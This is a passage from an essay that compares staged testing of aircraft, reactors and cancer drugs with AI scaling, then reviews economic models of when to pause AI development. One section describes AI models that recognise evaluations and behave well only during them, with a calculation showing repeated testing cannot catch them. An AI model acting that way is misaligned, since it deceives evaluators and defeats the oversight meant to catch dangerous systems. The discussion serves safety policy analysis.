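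The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore requires a margin. Under its *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), a manufacturer must show that an airliner is free of flutter up to 15 per cent above its design dive speed, the highest speed in its structural design. If that speed is 400 knots, the airliner must be free of flutter up to 460. The test aircraft flies no faster than its dive speed. For higher speeds, the manufacturer relies on calculations, which it checks against vibration tests on the ground and sometimes tests of models in a wind tunnel.

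In one common calculation, engineers assume that the structure itself supplies damping of 0.03. The aircraft must be stable without this damping up to the design dive speed, and with no more than 0.03 up to the 15 per cent margin. The *Code of Federal Regulations* also requires that in flight there be "no large and rapid reduction in damping" as the aircraft nears its top speed. The FAA sets no minimum damping for the flight test, but it wants engineers to look for a clear trend and to fly extra test points if they cannot find one. A smooth approach to the limit thus counts as evidence in its own right. An AI developer could apply the same standard by treating erratic test results as a reason to take smaller steps.

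### Bringing a reactor to power

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reproduction factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. A reactor is critical when k reaches 1 and the chain reaction sustains itself. Below 1, every chain dies out, but a stray neutron still produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

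neutrons, including itself. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The count soars near criticality, which makes it hard to extrapolate. Its inverse, 1 − k, falls smoothly to zero, so operators plot the inverse and see where the line is heading. They call this an inverse-multiplication plot.

Enrico Fermi used such a plot in Chicago in 1942 to build the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium. His group had already studied smaller piles that could not become critical, and by July its measurements were good enough to choose a design, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). As the pile grew, the group left a piece of indium foil near its centre each night and measured the foil's radioactivity in the morning. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) divides the square of the pile's effective radius by this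 reading, to allow for the pile's growing size. The result fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36, 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54.

Drawing a straight line through pairs of Fermi's readings shows what the group could have predicted at each stage:

| Readings used | Predicted critical layer |
| --- | --- |
| Layers 15 and 29 | 49 |
| Layers 29 and 36 | 49 |
| Layers 36 and 47 | 53 |
| Layers 47 and 51 | 55 |
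| Layers 51 and 54 | 56 |

The pile became critical at about layer 56, so the early predictions were wrong in the safe direction. Fermi's curve flattened as it fell, so extrapolating it in a straight line predicted criticality too soon. If a damping curve steepens, a straight line instead overestimates the pilot's remaining safety margin. Anyone extrapolating a dangerous ability in AI models would need to know which way the curve bends.

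The group used physical safeguards as well as the plot. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, the group inserted strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, and removed them once a day to take readings. Any one strip was enough to stop the reaction. Magnets held two safety rods outside the pile. If the neutron count rose above a set limit, the magnets would release the rods and weights would pull them in.

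On 2 December the group withdrew the last control rod in stages, and before each stage Fermi forecast how far the count would rise. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, he once marked the spot on the recorder's graph where he expected the trace to level off, and it did so a few minutes later. A witness quoted by the Nuclear Museum recalled that Fermi calculated each rise on a slide rule and was right every time. The forecasts let the group test the theory at each stage before relying on it for the next.

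The group also had time to react because a small share of neutrons, about 0.65 per cent for this kind of uranium, emerge seconds or longer after an atom splits. If k is only slightly above 1, the reaction cannot grow without these delayed neutrons, so it grows slowly. With all the cadmium out, the pile's k was about 1.0006, and the reaction doubled roughly once a minute. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a Los Alamos text, explains that if the prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction, it would double in a small fraction of a second. An operator could not respond that quickly. The pile was safe to run because its k exceeded 1 by less than a tenth of the amount at which prompt neutrons alone could sustain the reaction.

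Modern start-ups follow the same pattern. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (Regulatory Guide 1.68, 2013) describes an acceptable procedure. Operators predict the rod positions or boron concentration at which the reactor will go critical, and decide beforehand what to do if the reactor departs from the prediction. They approach criticality slowly enough that the reaction takes at least about 30 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. They set the automatic shutdown to trip at its lowest level, about 5 to 20 per cent of full power.

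After tests below 5 per cent power, the operators raise a pressurised-water reactor's power in steps, holding at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent. At each hold they compare measurements with predictions, check for leaks and unexpected radioactivity, and get management's approval to continue. Just before each rise, they reset the automatic shutdown to trigger at no more than 20 per cent beyond the next level. If power reaches that setting, the control rods go in whether or not anyone has noticed the overshoot. The NRC also wants the tests ordered so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

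The plant's own staff, not the NRC, approve each increase in power, but by then the NRC has already licensed the plant. The NRC also expects to see the test procedures about 60 days before the plant uses them, and its inspectors watch some of the tests and re-examine selected results. A strict regime can therefore let the company control each step, provided someone outside has approved the plan and can check whether the company follows it. The 2013 version is still the latest, although the NRC marked it for revision after a review in April 2023.

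### Raising a drug's dose

Doctors testing a new cancer drug look for the highest dose patients can tolerate. They have no equivalent of the inverse-multiplication plot, and each measurement may injure someone, so they have to decide from very little evidence.

For decades, most phase 1 cancer trials used a rule called 3+3. Three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious side effect, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves to a higher dose only if none of them has a serious side effect. If two or more patients have serious side effects at any dose, escalation stops, and the doctors normally recommend the next lower dose.

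If a dose seriously harms a share p of patients, it passes with probability

(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

The first term is the chance that none of the first three patients is harmed. The second is the chance that exactly one of them is harmed and none of the next three is. For p = 0.3 this gives 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.494, so a dose that harms 30 per cent of patients passes about 49 per cent of the time.

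| Share of patients harmed | Chance that the dose passes |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule also stops some trials of good drugs too soon. If four successive doses each harmed only 10 per cent of patients, all four would pass in about 67 per cent of trials, and the other third would stop at one of them. Smaller dose increases make early stopping more likely, because each extra dose adds another chance of a false alarm.

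A drug trial with six patients is very unlikely to detect rare harms. AI developers, by contrast, can run a test thousands of times without injuring anyone. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, developers can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in a thousand, but only if the runs resemble real use.

### Using all the data

The 3+3 rule ignores what happened at other doses. O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed the continual reassessment method as an alternative in 1990. Doctors choose a target, such as harm to 25 per cent of patients, and a curve relating dose to harm. After each patient or small group, they update the curve with all the results so far and give the next patient the dose whose estimated rate of harm is closest to the target.

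Suppose that four doses have initial estimates s of 5, 12, 25 and 40 per cent. The doctors let the true rate of harm be s^θ, where θ is 0.5, 1 or 2 with equal probability. A low θ means that the drug is more toxic than they thought, and a high one that it is less so. They give dose 2 to three patients and apply Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each θ by how well it predicted the result:

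| Patients harmed at dose 2 | Estimate for dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Next patient gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of three | 5% | 10% | 19% | 31% | Dose 3 |
| One of three | 15% | 25% | 38% | 52% | Dose 2 |
| Two of three | 20% | 31% | 46% | 60% | Dose 1 |

A result at one dose changes the estimates for all doses, even untested ones. The method also lets doctors lower the dose again. But they must trust the assumed curve relating dose to harm. If harm jumps at dose 3, good results at dose 2 will make dose 3 look safer than it is. Trials therefore usually forbid skipping an untested dose, even if the model's estimates support doing so.

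Larger trials, which compare a drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, face another problem. An independent committee looks at the results several times along the way and can recommend stopping. If it stops whenever the difference between the groups passes the usual 5 per cent test, five looks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14 per cent. Statisticians therefore use group-sequential boundaries, which demand stronger evidence at each look and keep the overall chance at 5 per cent. The figures below are for five equally spaced looks. They show how many standard errors, the usual unit of chance variation, must separate the groups:

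| Look | No correction | Pocock's boundary | O'Brien and Fleming's boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes early stopping very hard, which suits trials where a lucky start might otherwise be mistaken for success. It would be a poor choice for detecting danger, and committees often stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. A developer that tests a model at several points during training faces the same choice, because correcting for repeated tests prevents needless pauses but also delays necessary ones.

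### TGN1412 and BIA 10-2474

Doctors also stagger doses within a group, so that if one volunteer reacts badly they can stop before dosing the rest. The gap between volunteers has to be longer than the time the harm takes to appear. If the harm appears after 90 minutes and a new volunteer gets the drug every ten minutes, nine more people will have had it by the time the first reaction appears.

In March 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system, about ten minutes apart. Suntharalingam and colleagues, who treated them, reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that all six had a violent inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes of their dose and were critically ill within 16 hours. All survived, but one lost toes and parts of his fingers. Spacing the doses two hours apart would probably have limited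 the harm to one man.

The starting dose was a five-hundredth of the amount that monkeys had tolerated, but this safety margin gave no protection because it rested on the mistaken assumption that monkeys would react to the drug as people do. The monkeys lacked the drug's target on a type of immune cell that is important in people, so they could not show the reaction. Later estimates suggested that the first human dose had occupied about 90 per cent of the drug's targets in the body, which meant the trial had started near the drug's maximum effect.

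A British expert group under Gordon Duff recommended a lower starting dose for such drugs and longer gaps between dosing one volunteer and the next. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency advised companies to consider the smallest dose expected to have any biological effect in people, as well as the largest that animals tolerate. Britain also arranged for experts to review high-risk trials before they were approved.

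A trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug intended for pain among other conditions, went wrong in a different way in Rennes, France, in January 2016. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious harm. Other groups had taken 2.5, 5, 10 and then 20 milligrams a day for ten days. The next group took 50 milligrams a day, 2.5 times the previous dose, although each earlier step had only doubled it. One man fell ill on the fifth day and later died. Four of the other five who were taking the drug had neurological symptoms.

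The volunteers on 20-milligram doses had each received 200 milligrams in total, and the man who died had received 250. Nobody had seen an injury of this kind at the lower doses. A gap of a day between volunteers would not have helped, since the harm took several days to appear. The investigators had a warning when the man went to hospital, but they still gave the other five another dose the next morning.

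An expert committee of the French medicines agency criticised the size of the last dose increase and pointed out that much lower doses had already blocked the drug's intended target, which left little reason to go higher. Laboratory work in 2017 found that the drug also acted on several other enzymes, though the exact cause of the injuries remains uncertain. The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance that year to cover repeated doses as well as first doses. It now expects companies to set a maximum exposure and stopping rules in advance, and to review the data before dosing each new group.

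Both trials followed a staged plan that regulators had approved. Small steps did not help when harm came with little or no warning, and the investigators' timetable did not allow for a delay between cause and effect.

### What staging depends on

The Chicago pile had a count that changed predictably before the danger, equations that Fermi could test against it, and rods that ended the reaction within seconds. AI scaling compares as follows:

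| Condition | Aircraft | Reactor | Drug trial | AI scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable precursor | Damping, sometimes only within a few knots of flutter | Inverse neutron count | Mild side effects and blood tests, sometimes nothing | Partial success at dangerous tasks, with no known distance to danger |
| Tested theory for extrapolating it | Flutter equations, checked on the ground and in flight | Neutron multiplication, checked at every stage | Dose curves and animal tests, which can mislead | Trends in loss and test scores, but no theory of which abilities appear when |
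| Fast retreat | The pilot slows down, if the structure holds | Control rods drop in | Doctors stop dosing but cannot take back a dose | The developer can switch off a model but not recover stolen weights |
| Harm confined to the test | Mostly the crew | The plant and its surroundings, with little radioactive waste at first | A few volunteers who have consented | Depends on the model's access to networks, staff and customers |
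| Outside authority | The FAA certifies the design | The NRC licenses the plant and inspects the tests | Regulators and ethics committees approve the trial | Mostly the company itself, under laws that require disclosure |

Developers and governments could choose to meet several of these conditions. Developers could test new models on isolated machines, set monitoring to cut off a model's access automatically, and reset its limits at each stage as reactor operators do. Engineers took similar precautions to study flutter. Tech Briefs describes a small test wing that NASA flew on a fixture beneath an F-15B, so that the experiment did not require the aircraft's own wings to flutter. Governments could supply the outside authority.

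The missing theory is a harder problem. Fermi could predict where the trace would level off, but nobody can yet predict which dangerous ability will appear when pretraining loss falls by another 0.02. Developers could at least make forecasts as he did, by giving an outside body predicted ranges for the model's scores on dangerous tasks before each training run. A result outside the range would delay the next step even if the model seemed harmless, because it would show that the company did not understand what it was scaling. A company could give very wide ranges to avoid being wrong, so the outside body would need to reject forecasts too vague to support a decision.

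### The case for an aviation model

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes regulating frontier AI roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. It compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Society required these products to pass tests, so it did not have to choose between banning them and trusting their makers.

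The proposal would require a qualified third party to test models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. A government could block or reverse a release if the model posed an unacceptable risk in those areas, subject to protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

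Amodei argues that such rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024. People could see that AI might become dangerous but did not know how to test for it, so detailed laws might have imposed useless work and missed the main risks. Disclosure came first, to gather evidence for better rules. He thinks the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview have since shown that such rules are no longer premature.

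The proposal would address the largest gap in the table that a law can fill, which is that a developer can currently judge its own tests and then release the model. An outside tester with no product to sell would have less reason to read an ambiguous result favourably, and a power to block release would give its findings some force.

Aviation also shows how such a regime can weaken. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet, which they could do because they knew where every aircraft was. Regulators could similarly withdraw an AI model that runs only on its developer's machines, but not one whose weights anyone can download.

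The proposed power covers only release, but the dangerous steps in scaling may come earlier, in training or internal use. Aviation has rules for test flights, which take place before certification.

Accidents also taught regulators much of what they know about flutter. In 1931 the only US requirement was that no surface should show signs of it. According to the history in the FAA guide, regulators added design rules in 1934 in view of experience in service, a speed margin in the 1940s, and tests for single failures in 1964. They added combinations of failures after service experience showed that single failures were not enough. Each accident was terrible but limited, and the industry could learn from it. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aircraft may not last, and he expects to need stricter measures if the strongest AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more closely than aircraft.

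### When the test changes the result

The most serious objection to modelling AI tests on aviation is that an AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. There is growing evidence that models do recognise tests, and more effort by the testers will not necessarily solve the problem. An airframe has the same damping whether or not anyone is measuring it, so if engineers get a misleading result by shaking it too weakly, they can correct that by shaking harder.

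Suppose that 20 per cent of new models are dangerous, that a test catches 90 per cent of those, and that it never gives a false alarm. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 per cent.

If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave perfectly in it, the chance rises to 12 per cent. Repeating the test reduces the first figure almost to zero, as long as the errors are independent. It cannot reduce the second below 11 per cent, because the models that recognise the test will pass every time. Extra test points are therefore useful to a flutter engineer but do not reduce this remaining risk.

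Volkswagen deceived regulators with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully cleaned its diesel cars' exhaust only then. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real work, or make the two so similar that the model cannot tell them apart. But Volkswagen's cars were already on the road when researchers discovered this, and a developer that waits for evidence from real work has already taken part of the step by putting the model to use.

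*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) argues that where a technology or its operators may react to regulation, for instance by circumventing it, regulators should prepare to cope with harm as well as to prevent it. For AI, this is a reason to limit what a model can access even after it has passed its tests. A developer would also have to keep monitoring a certified model for behaviour that the tests did not show, whereas an airline can treat a certified aircraft as safe within its approved limits.

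## Optimal stopping models of when to pause

Engineers learned how fast to raise an aircraft's speed or a reactor's power from decades of flights and reactor start-ups. AI developers have no such record, so several economists and a philosopher have tried to use assumptions about risk, benefit and learning to calculate when to pause. Most of their models are optimal stopping problems, in which someone decides in each period whether to continue or stop for good.

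### The recursion

An optimal stopping problem starts from a state, s, which is everything about the present that matters to the decision, such as the current chance of catastrophe. Let G(s) be the value of stopping now, b(s) the benefit of going on for one more period, and β the worth today of one unit received next period. The value of being in state s is then

V(s) = max{G(s), b(s) + β × E[V(s′)]},

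where s′ is next period's state and E takes the average over everything it could turn out to be. The equation is a recursion, because V stands on both sides. A computer can solve it by starting from a final date, when only stopping is possible, and working backwards. The answer is often a cut-off, a state at which stopping and going on are worth the same. McDonald and Siegel's hurdle for investment is a cut-off of this kind.

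For a developer deciding when to release a finished model, "stopping" means releasing it, and pausing means continuing to wait.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a safe model brings 10, a catastrophe costs 60, and a benefit one period away counts for 0.9 of its value today. This time, research makes the model safer instead of revealing whether it is safe, and each period of research removes a fifth of the risk p. Releasing now is worth 10(1 − p) − 60p, or 10 − 70p, so

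V(p) = max{10 − 70p, 0.9 × V(0.8p)}.

At the cut-off, releasing now is worth the same as releasing after one more period: 10 − 70p = 0.9 × (10 − 56p), which gives p = 5.1 per cent. A developer that starts at 20 per cent should wait seven periods and release at 4.2 per cent. The pace of research changes both the cut-off and the wait:

| Risk removed each period | Release once the risk is below | Wait, starting from 20% |
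| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.3% | For ever |
| 5% | 9.9% | 14 periods |
| 20% | 5.1% | 7 periods |
| 50% | 2.6% | 3 periods |

Faster research leads the developer to require a lower risk before proceeding, but it still shortens the wait. In this model, the developer always knows the current risk. If it has to learn the risk from tests, the model's state is instead the developer's belief about the risk, updated after each result.

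### Jones: a known risk and nothing to learn

In the simplest economic model of AI risk, the planner has nothing to learn. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, assumes that AI raises economic growth by g a year and carries a known yearly risk δ of human extinction. The planner runs the AI for some years and then switches it off, so "stopping" here means halting AI.

Let c be consumption, u(c) the utility people get from it, and u′(c) the utility of a little more. Another year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) in utility and loses δ × u(c) on average. The planner should switch off when the two are equal, or when

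u(c)/[c × u′(c)] = g/δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer, because extra consumption then matters less relative to staying alive. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk, the planner should run it until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

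How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Curvature γ | Years of running the AI | Chance of surviving them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 96% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 98% |

At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on. Economists disagree about the right curvature, which in this model determines whether humanity should accept a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance of extinction.

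The reason is that utility has an upper limit when γ is 2. On a scale where life today is worth 6, unlimited wealth would be worth 7. An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would therefore justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14 per cent, ignoring discounting and the growth that would have happened anyway. If the AI also doubled people's lifespans, the maximum acceptable risk would rise to 1 − 6/14, or 57 per cent. Longer life raises the maximum much more than wealth does because it adds years like those extinction takes away, and extra years lose value more slowly than extra consumption.

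Pausing is useless in Jones's model because the risk never changes. A later extension lets the planner pause first and assumes that the yearly risk declines during the pause. If it declines by about 10 per cent a year, a five-year pause cuts it from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent. The first calculations justified a pause in only a few cases, but the code had sometimes settled on a local optimum. A correction in August 2025 revealed pauses that the code had missed.

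### Learning about harm while people use the technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks by waiting. A disaster may or may not be coming, and if it comes, some of the sectors already using the technology may be unable to give it up. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, regardless of how few firms have adopted the technology.

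In their *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) derive a cut-off level of damage. Sectors in which a disaster would do less damage than this should adopt the technology, and the others should wait. The cut-off rises as the suspected danger fades, so the best course is gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later.

They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when productivity grows faster. Suppose that adopting this year instead of next brings a benefit of 1. There is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster this year and an even chance that the sector would then be stuck with damage of 3 a year, growing at the same rate as productivity. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and growth of 2 per cent, the damage has a present value of 3/(0.05 − 0.02) = 100. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5,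 so the sector should adopt. With growth of 4 per cent, the present value is 300 and the expected loss is 1.5, so the sector should wait. Faster growth favours waiting because a sector that is stuck suffers the damage in every later year, whereas waiting a year gives up only one year's benefit.

Firms that ignore the harm they cause others do not follow the best path. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a rule that applies equally to every sector helps but generally does not fully correct this. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* summarises their tentative advice as slower deployment, with a tax on machine learning and restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

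Gans (2025), in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by changing the assumption about how people learn. If people discover harms only through real use, slow adoption also slows learning. Suppose the chance of discovering a harm each year is proportional to the number of users. If discovery takes ten years on average when a tenth of the population uses the technology, it takes two years when half does. Ten years of use by a tenth of the population causes the same total harm as two years of use by half, so slow adoption only postpones the benefits.

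That calculation holds only if users can stop using the technology once they know about the harm. If they can't, it matters a great deal whether a tenth or half of the population is stuck with it. Gans's case for speed is therefore stronger when adoption is reversible, while Acemoglu and Lensman build irreversibility into their model.

Gans's assumptions fit bad advice or biased decisions from a model that runs on its developer's machines, where the harm shows up in use and the developer can correct it. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions fit irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights. In a separate paper, Gans finds that remedies applied after harm occurs, particularly legal liability, work better than restrictions imposed beforehand in many scenarios. Liability is weaker against a company that would go bankrupt before paying.

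### Bostrom: the interests of people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats waiting for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as itself deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a safe superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares the decision to a patient choosing when to have a risky operation rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

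The model uses a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people now alive. Their average remaining life expectancy is about 40 years. A successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to launch, a chance x of killing everyone is worth taking as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which allows a risk of up to about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

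Waiting for safety research lowers the acceptable risk considerably. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of a launch. Expected life is longest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

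| Risk removed each year | Starting at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are long only when the risk is high and research is neither very fast nor nearly useless. Bostrom reports that this pattern persists when the assumptions change, but that the lengths of the delays change little only if research makes reasonable progress. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the 4.6-year wait in the table stays at 4.6 years, while the 14.3-year wait lengthens to 76. If life after success is also twice as good as life now, the 76-year wait drops to 27.

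Bostrom then lets the pace of safety research vary. In one scenario, developers will be able to build a superintelligent system in five years, and until then research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year. Once the system exists, researchers can study it directly and use its help. Risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 10 per cent for five more years and 2 per cent after that. The best pause before launch lasts 3.6 months if the initial risk is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and three years if it is 80 per cent. If the planner could also skip the first five years, the best plan at an initial risk of 20 per cent would be to skip them and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom uses the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this approach of developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch.

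In the last version, the planner does not know the risk and learns about it from tests. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. A test fails with a probability equal to the true risk, and the planner runs a new one each time research has removed another fifth of the risk. The initial risk averages 50 per cent, and one test at that point would move the planner's estimate to about 20 per cent after a pass or 80 per cent after a fail. The best policy is then a conditional pause, which ends early after good results and continues after bad ones.

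In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk slightly. Testing is worthwhile in both scenarios, although the model leaves out AI systems that can recognise when they are being tested.

### Objections to counting only the living

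LessWrong commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected mainly to its use of years of healthy life as the standard. One pointed out that people also want other things, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classes the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

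Bostrom replied that the person-affecting standard is only one part of a sensible view. Other commenters defended the standard, arguing that most people do care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends.

The optimal wait depends heavily on the standard used to judge a launch. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of a launch against the risk of some other catastrophe while humanity waits. If the aim is humanity's survival, ordinary deaths no longer count as a reason to hurry, and the acceptable launch risk becomes m/(m + r), where m is the yearly chance of another catastrophe and r is the rate at which research reduces the launch risk. If m is 0.1 per cent and research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, the planner should launch once the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. Starting from 20 per cent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight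 months under Bostrom's standard.

Binder also notes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Bostrom's results are therefore useful even to someone who rejects the standard, because they indicate how a powerful person who hoped to live to see the benefits might choose, and the old and the sick would gain most from hurrying.

Bostrom draws no direct policy advice from the numbers, because a badly run pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later pauses, or let computing power accumulate and cause a sudden leap afterwards. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when a leading developer uses its own lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

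### Gan: a ceiling and a deadline

Bostrom assumes the planner knows how fast research reduces the risk, while Gan asks what a regulator can promise without knowing that rate. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a cap on the risk each frontier company may create per month. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan turns the cap into a promised ceiling on the monthly hazard, and the estimate into a promised deadline under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

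The hazard rate at time t is

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S).

F is capability, on a scale from 0 (AI that fully automates software engineering) to 1 (AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task). F′ is the rate at which F rises. The state hazard is h, the step hazard per unit of capability is k, and the stock of safety knowledge is S. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

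Near the end of the climb, the state hazard alone must be below the ceiling C, so h(1) × e^(−S) ≤ C. Rearranging gives the minimum stock of safety knowledge:

S ≥ ln[h(1)/C].

In Gan's scenario, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month without any safety knowledge, and the ceiling across three companies is 0.0492 a month. The hazard is 57 times the ceiling (ln 57 ≈ 4.05), so the developer has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

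At full speed, the developer puts 5 per cent of its compute into safety research, which adds 0.086 to S each month. Using all of its compute, 20 times as much, would make learning only 2.74 times as fast, because research has diminishing returns. S can therefore grow by at most 0.236 a month, and reaching 4.05 at that rate takes 17.2 months.

The climb takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research were less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even spending all 30 months on it would not be enough. A regulator who cannot rule out such low productivity cannot promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline under any rule.

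### Learn first, then replay

A productivity of 0.57 may still not be enough, because a developer that spends all its compute on safety never builds the final model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that includes safety research and still produces the final model. Under "learn-then-replay", the developer holds capability constant for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. It then increases capability along the same path as a full-speed developer, one year later.

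The replay takes a smaller share of compute because compute doubles every six months in the scenario. Capability research that would have taken half of the developer's compute takes an eighth a year later, and the remaining seven eighths can go to safety.

Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. At that level, the year of learning adds 1.96 to S and the replay adds 2.78. The total of 4.74 is more than 4.05 because the replay must also cover the step hazard, which doubles the hazard at the last stage. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results neither provide a policy that meets both promises nor rule one out.

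At its limit of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. This comparison understates the gain because the 75 per cent figure assumes the full fitted productivity. At half that productivity, the risk at full speed would be 94 per cent. At the fitted productivity, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 per cent risk.

Customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have had. Few companies could afford such a delay without outside money. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the fitted value, a version with 7.5 months of learning reduces customers' loss to 4.1 per cent over the same five years. That version leaves an 8 per cent risk even if productivity equals the fitted value.

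The ceiling alone limits risk much less than it seems to. A hazard at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.48, which is a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay does far better only because its hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the climb.

A ceiling can raise the total risk when safety research is unproductive, because the developer has to slow down and spends more months in danger. At half the fitted productivity, the simple controller that Gan simulates needs 25 months of delay to stay under the ceiling and raises the total risk by 6.6 percentage points. That result assumes that the full-speed risk stays at 75 per cent. If less productive research also makes full speed more dangerous, the same ceiling lowers the risk by 5.4 points but requires 33 months of delay. If the developer instead gives fixed shares of compute to customers and safety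 research, the timetable stays the same at any productivity, but the risk varies.

### Whether to pause early or late

The value of pausing for a month, measured in cumulative hazard avoided, is

mA − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard incurred during the pause. At the start of the climb, with safety research at its usual share, mA − w is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117. This value falls as the climb proceeds, because less hazard lies ahead and the developer's current model becomes more dangerous. After month 15.9 it is negative, so a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

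An early pause is not always better. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and methods learned on a weak model may stop working on a strong one. Gan's exact condition is that a later pause is better only if its extra protection from then on exceeds the protection lost in the meantime plus any extra hazard during the pause itself. For a 12-month pause that moves capability research into safety, starting from a 75 per cent risk, the results are:

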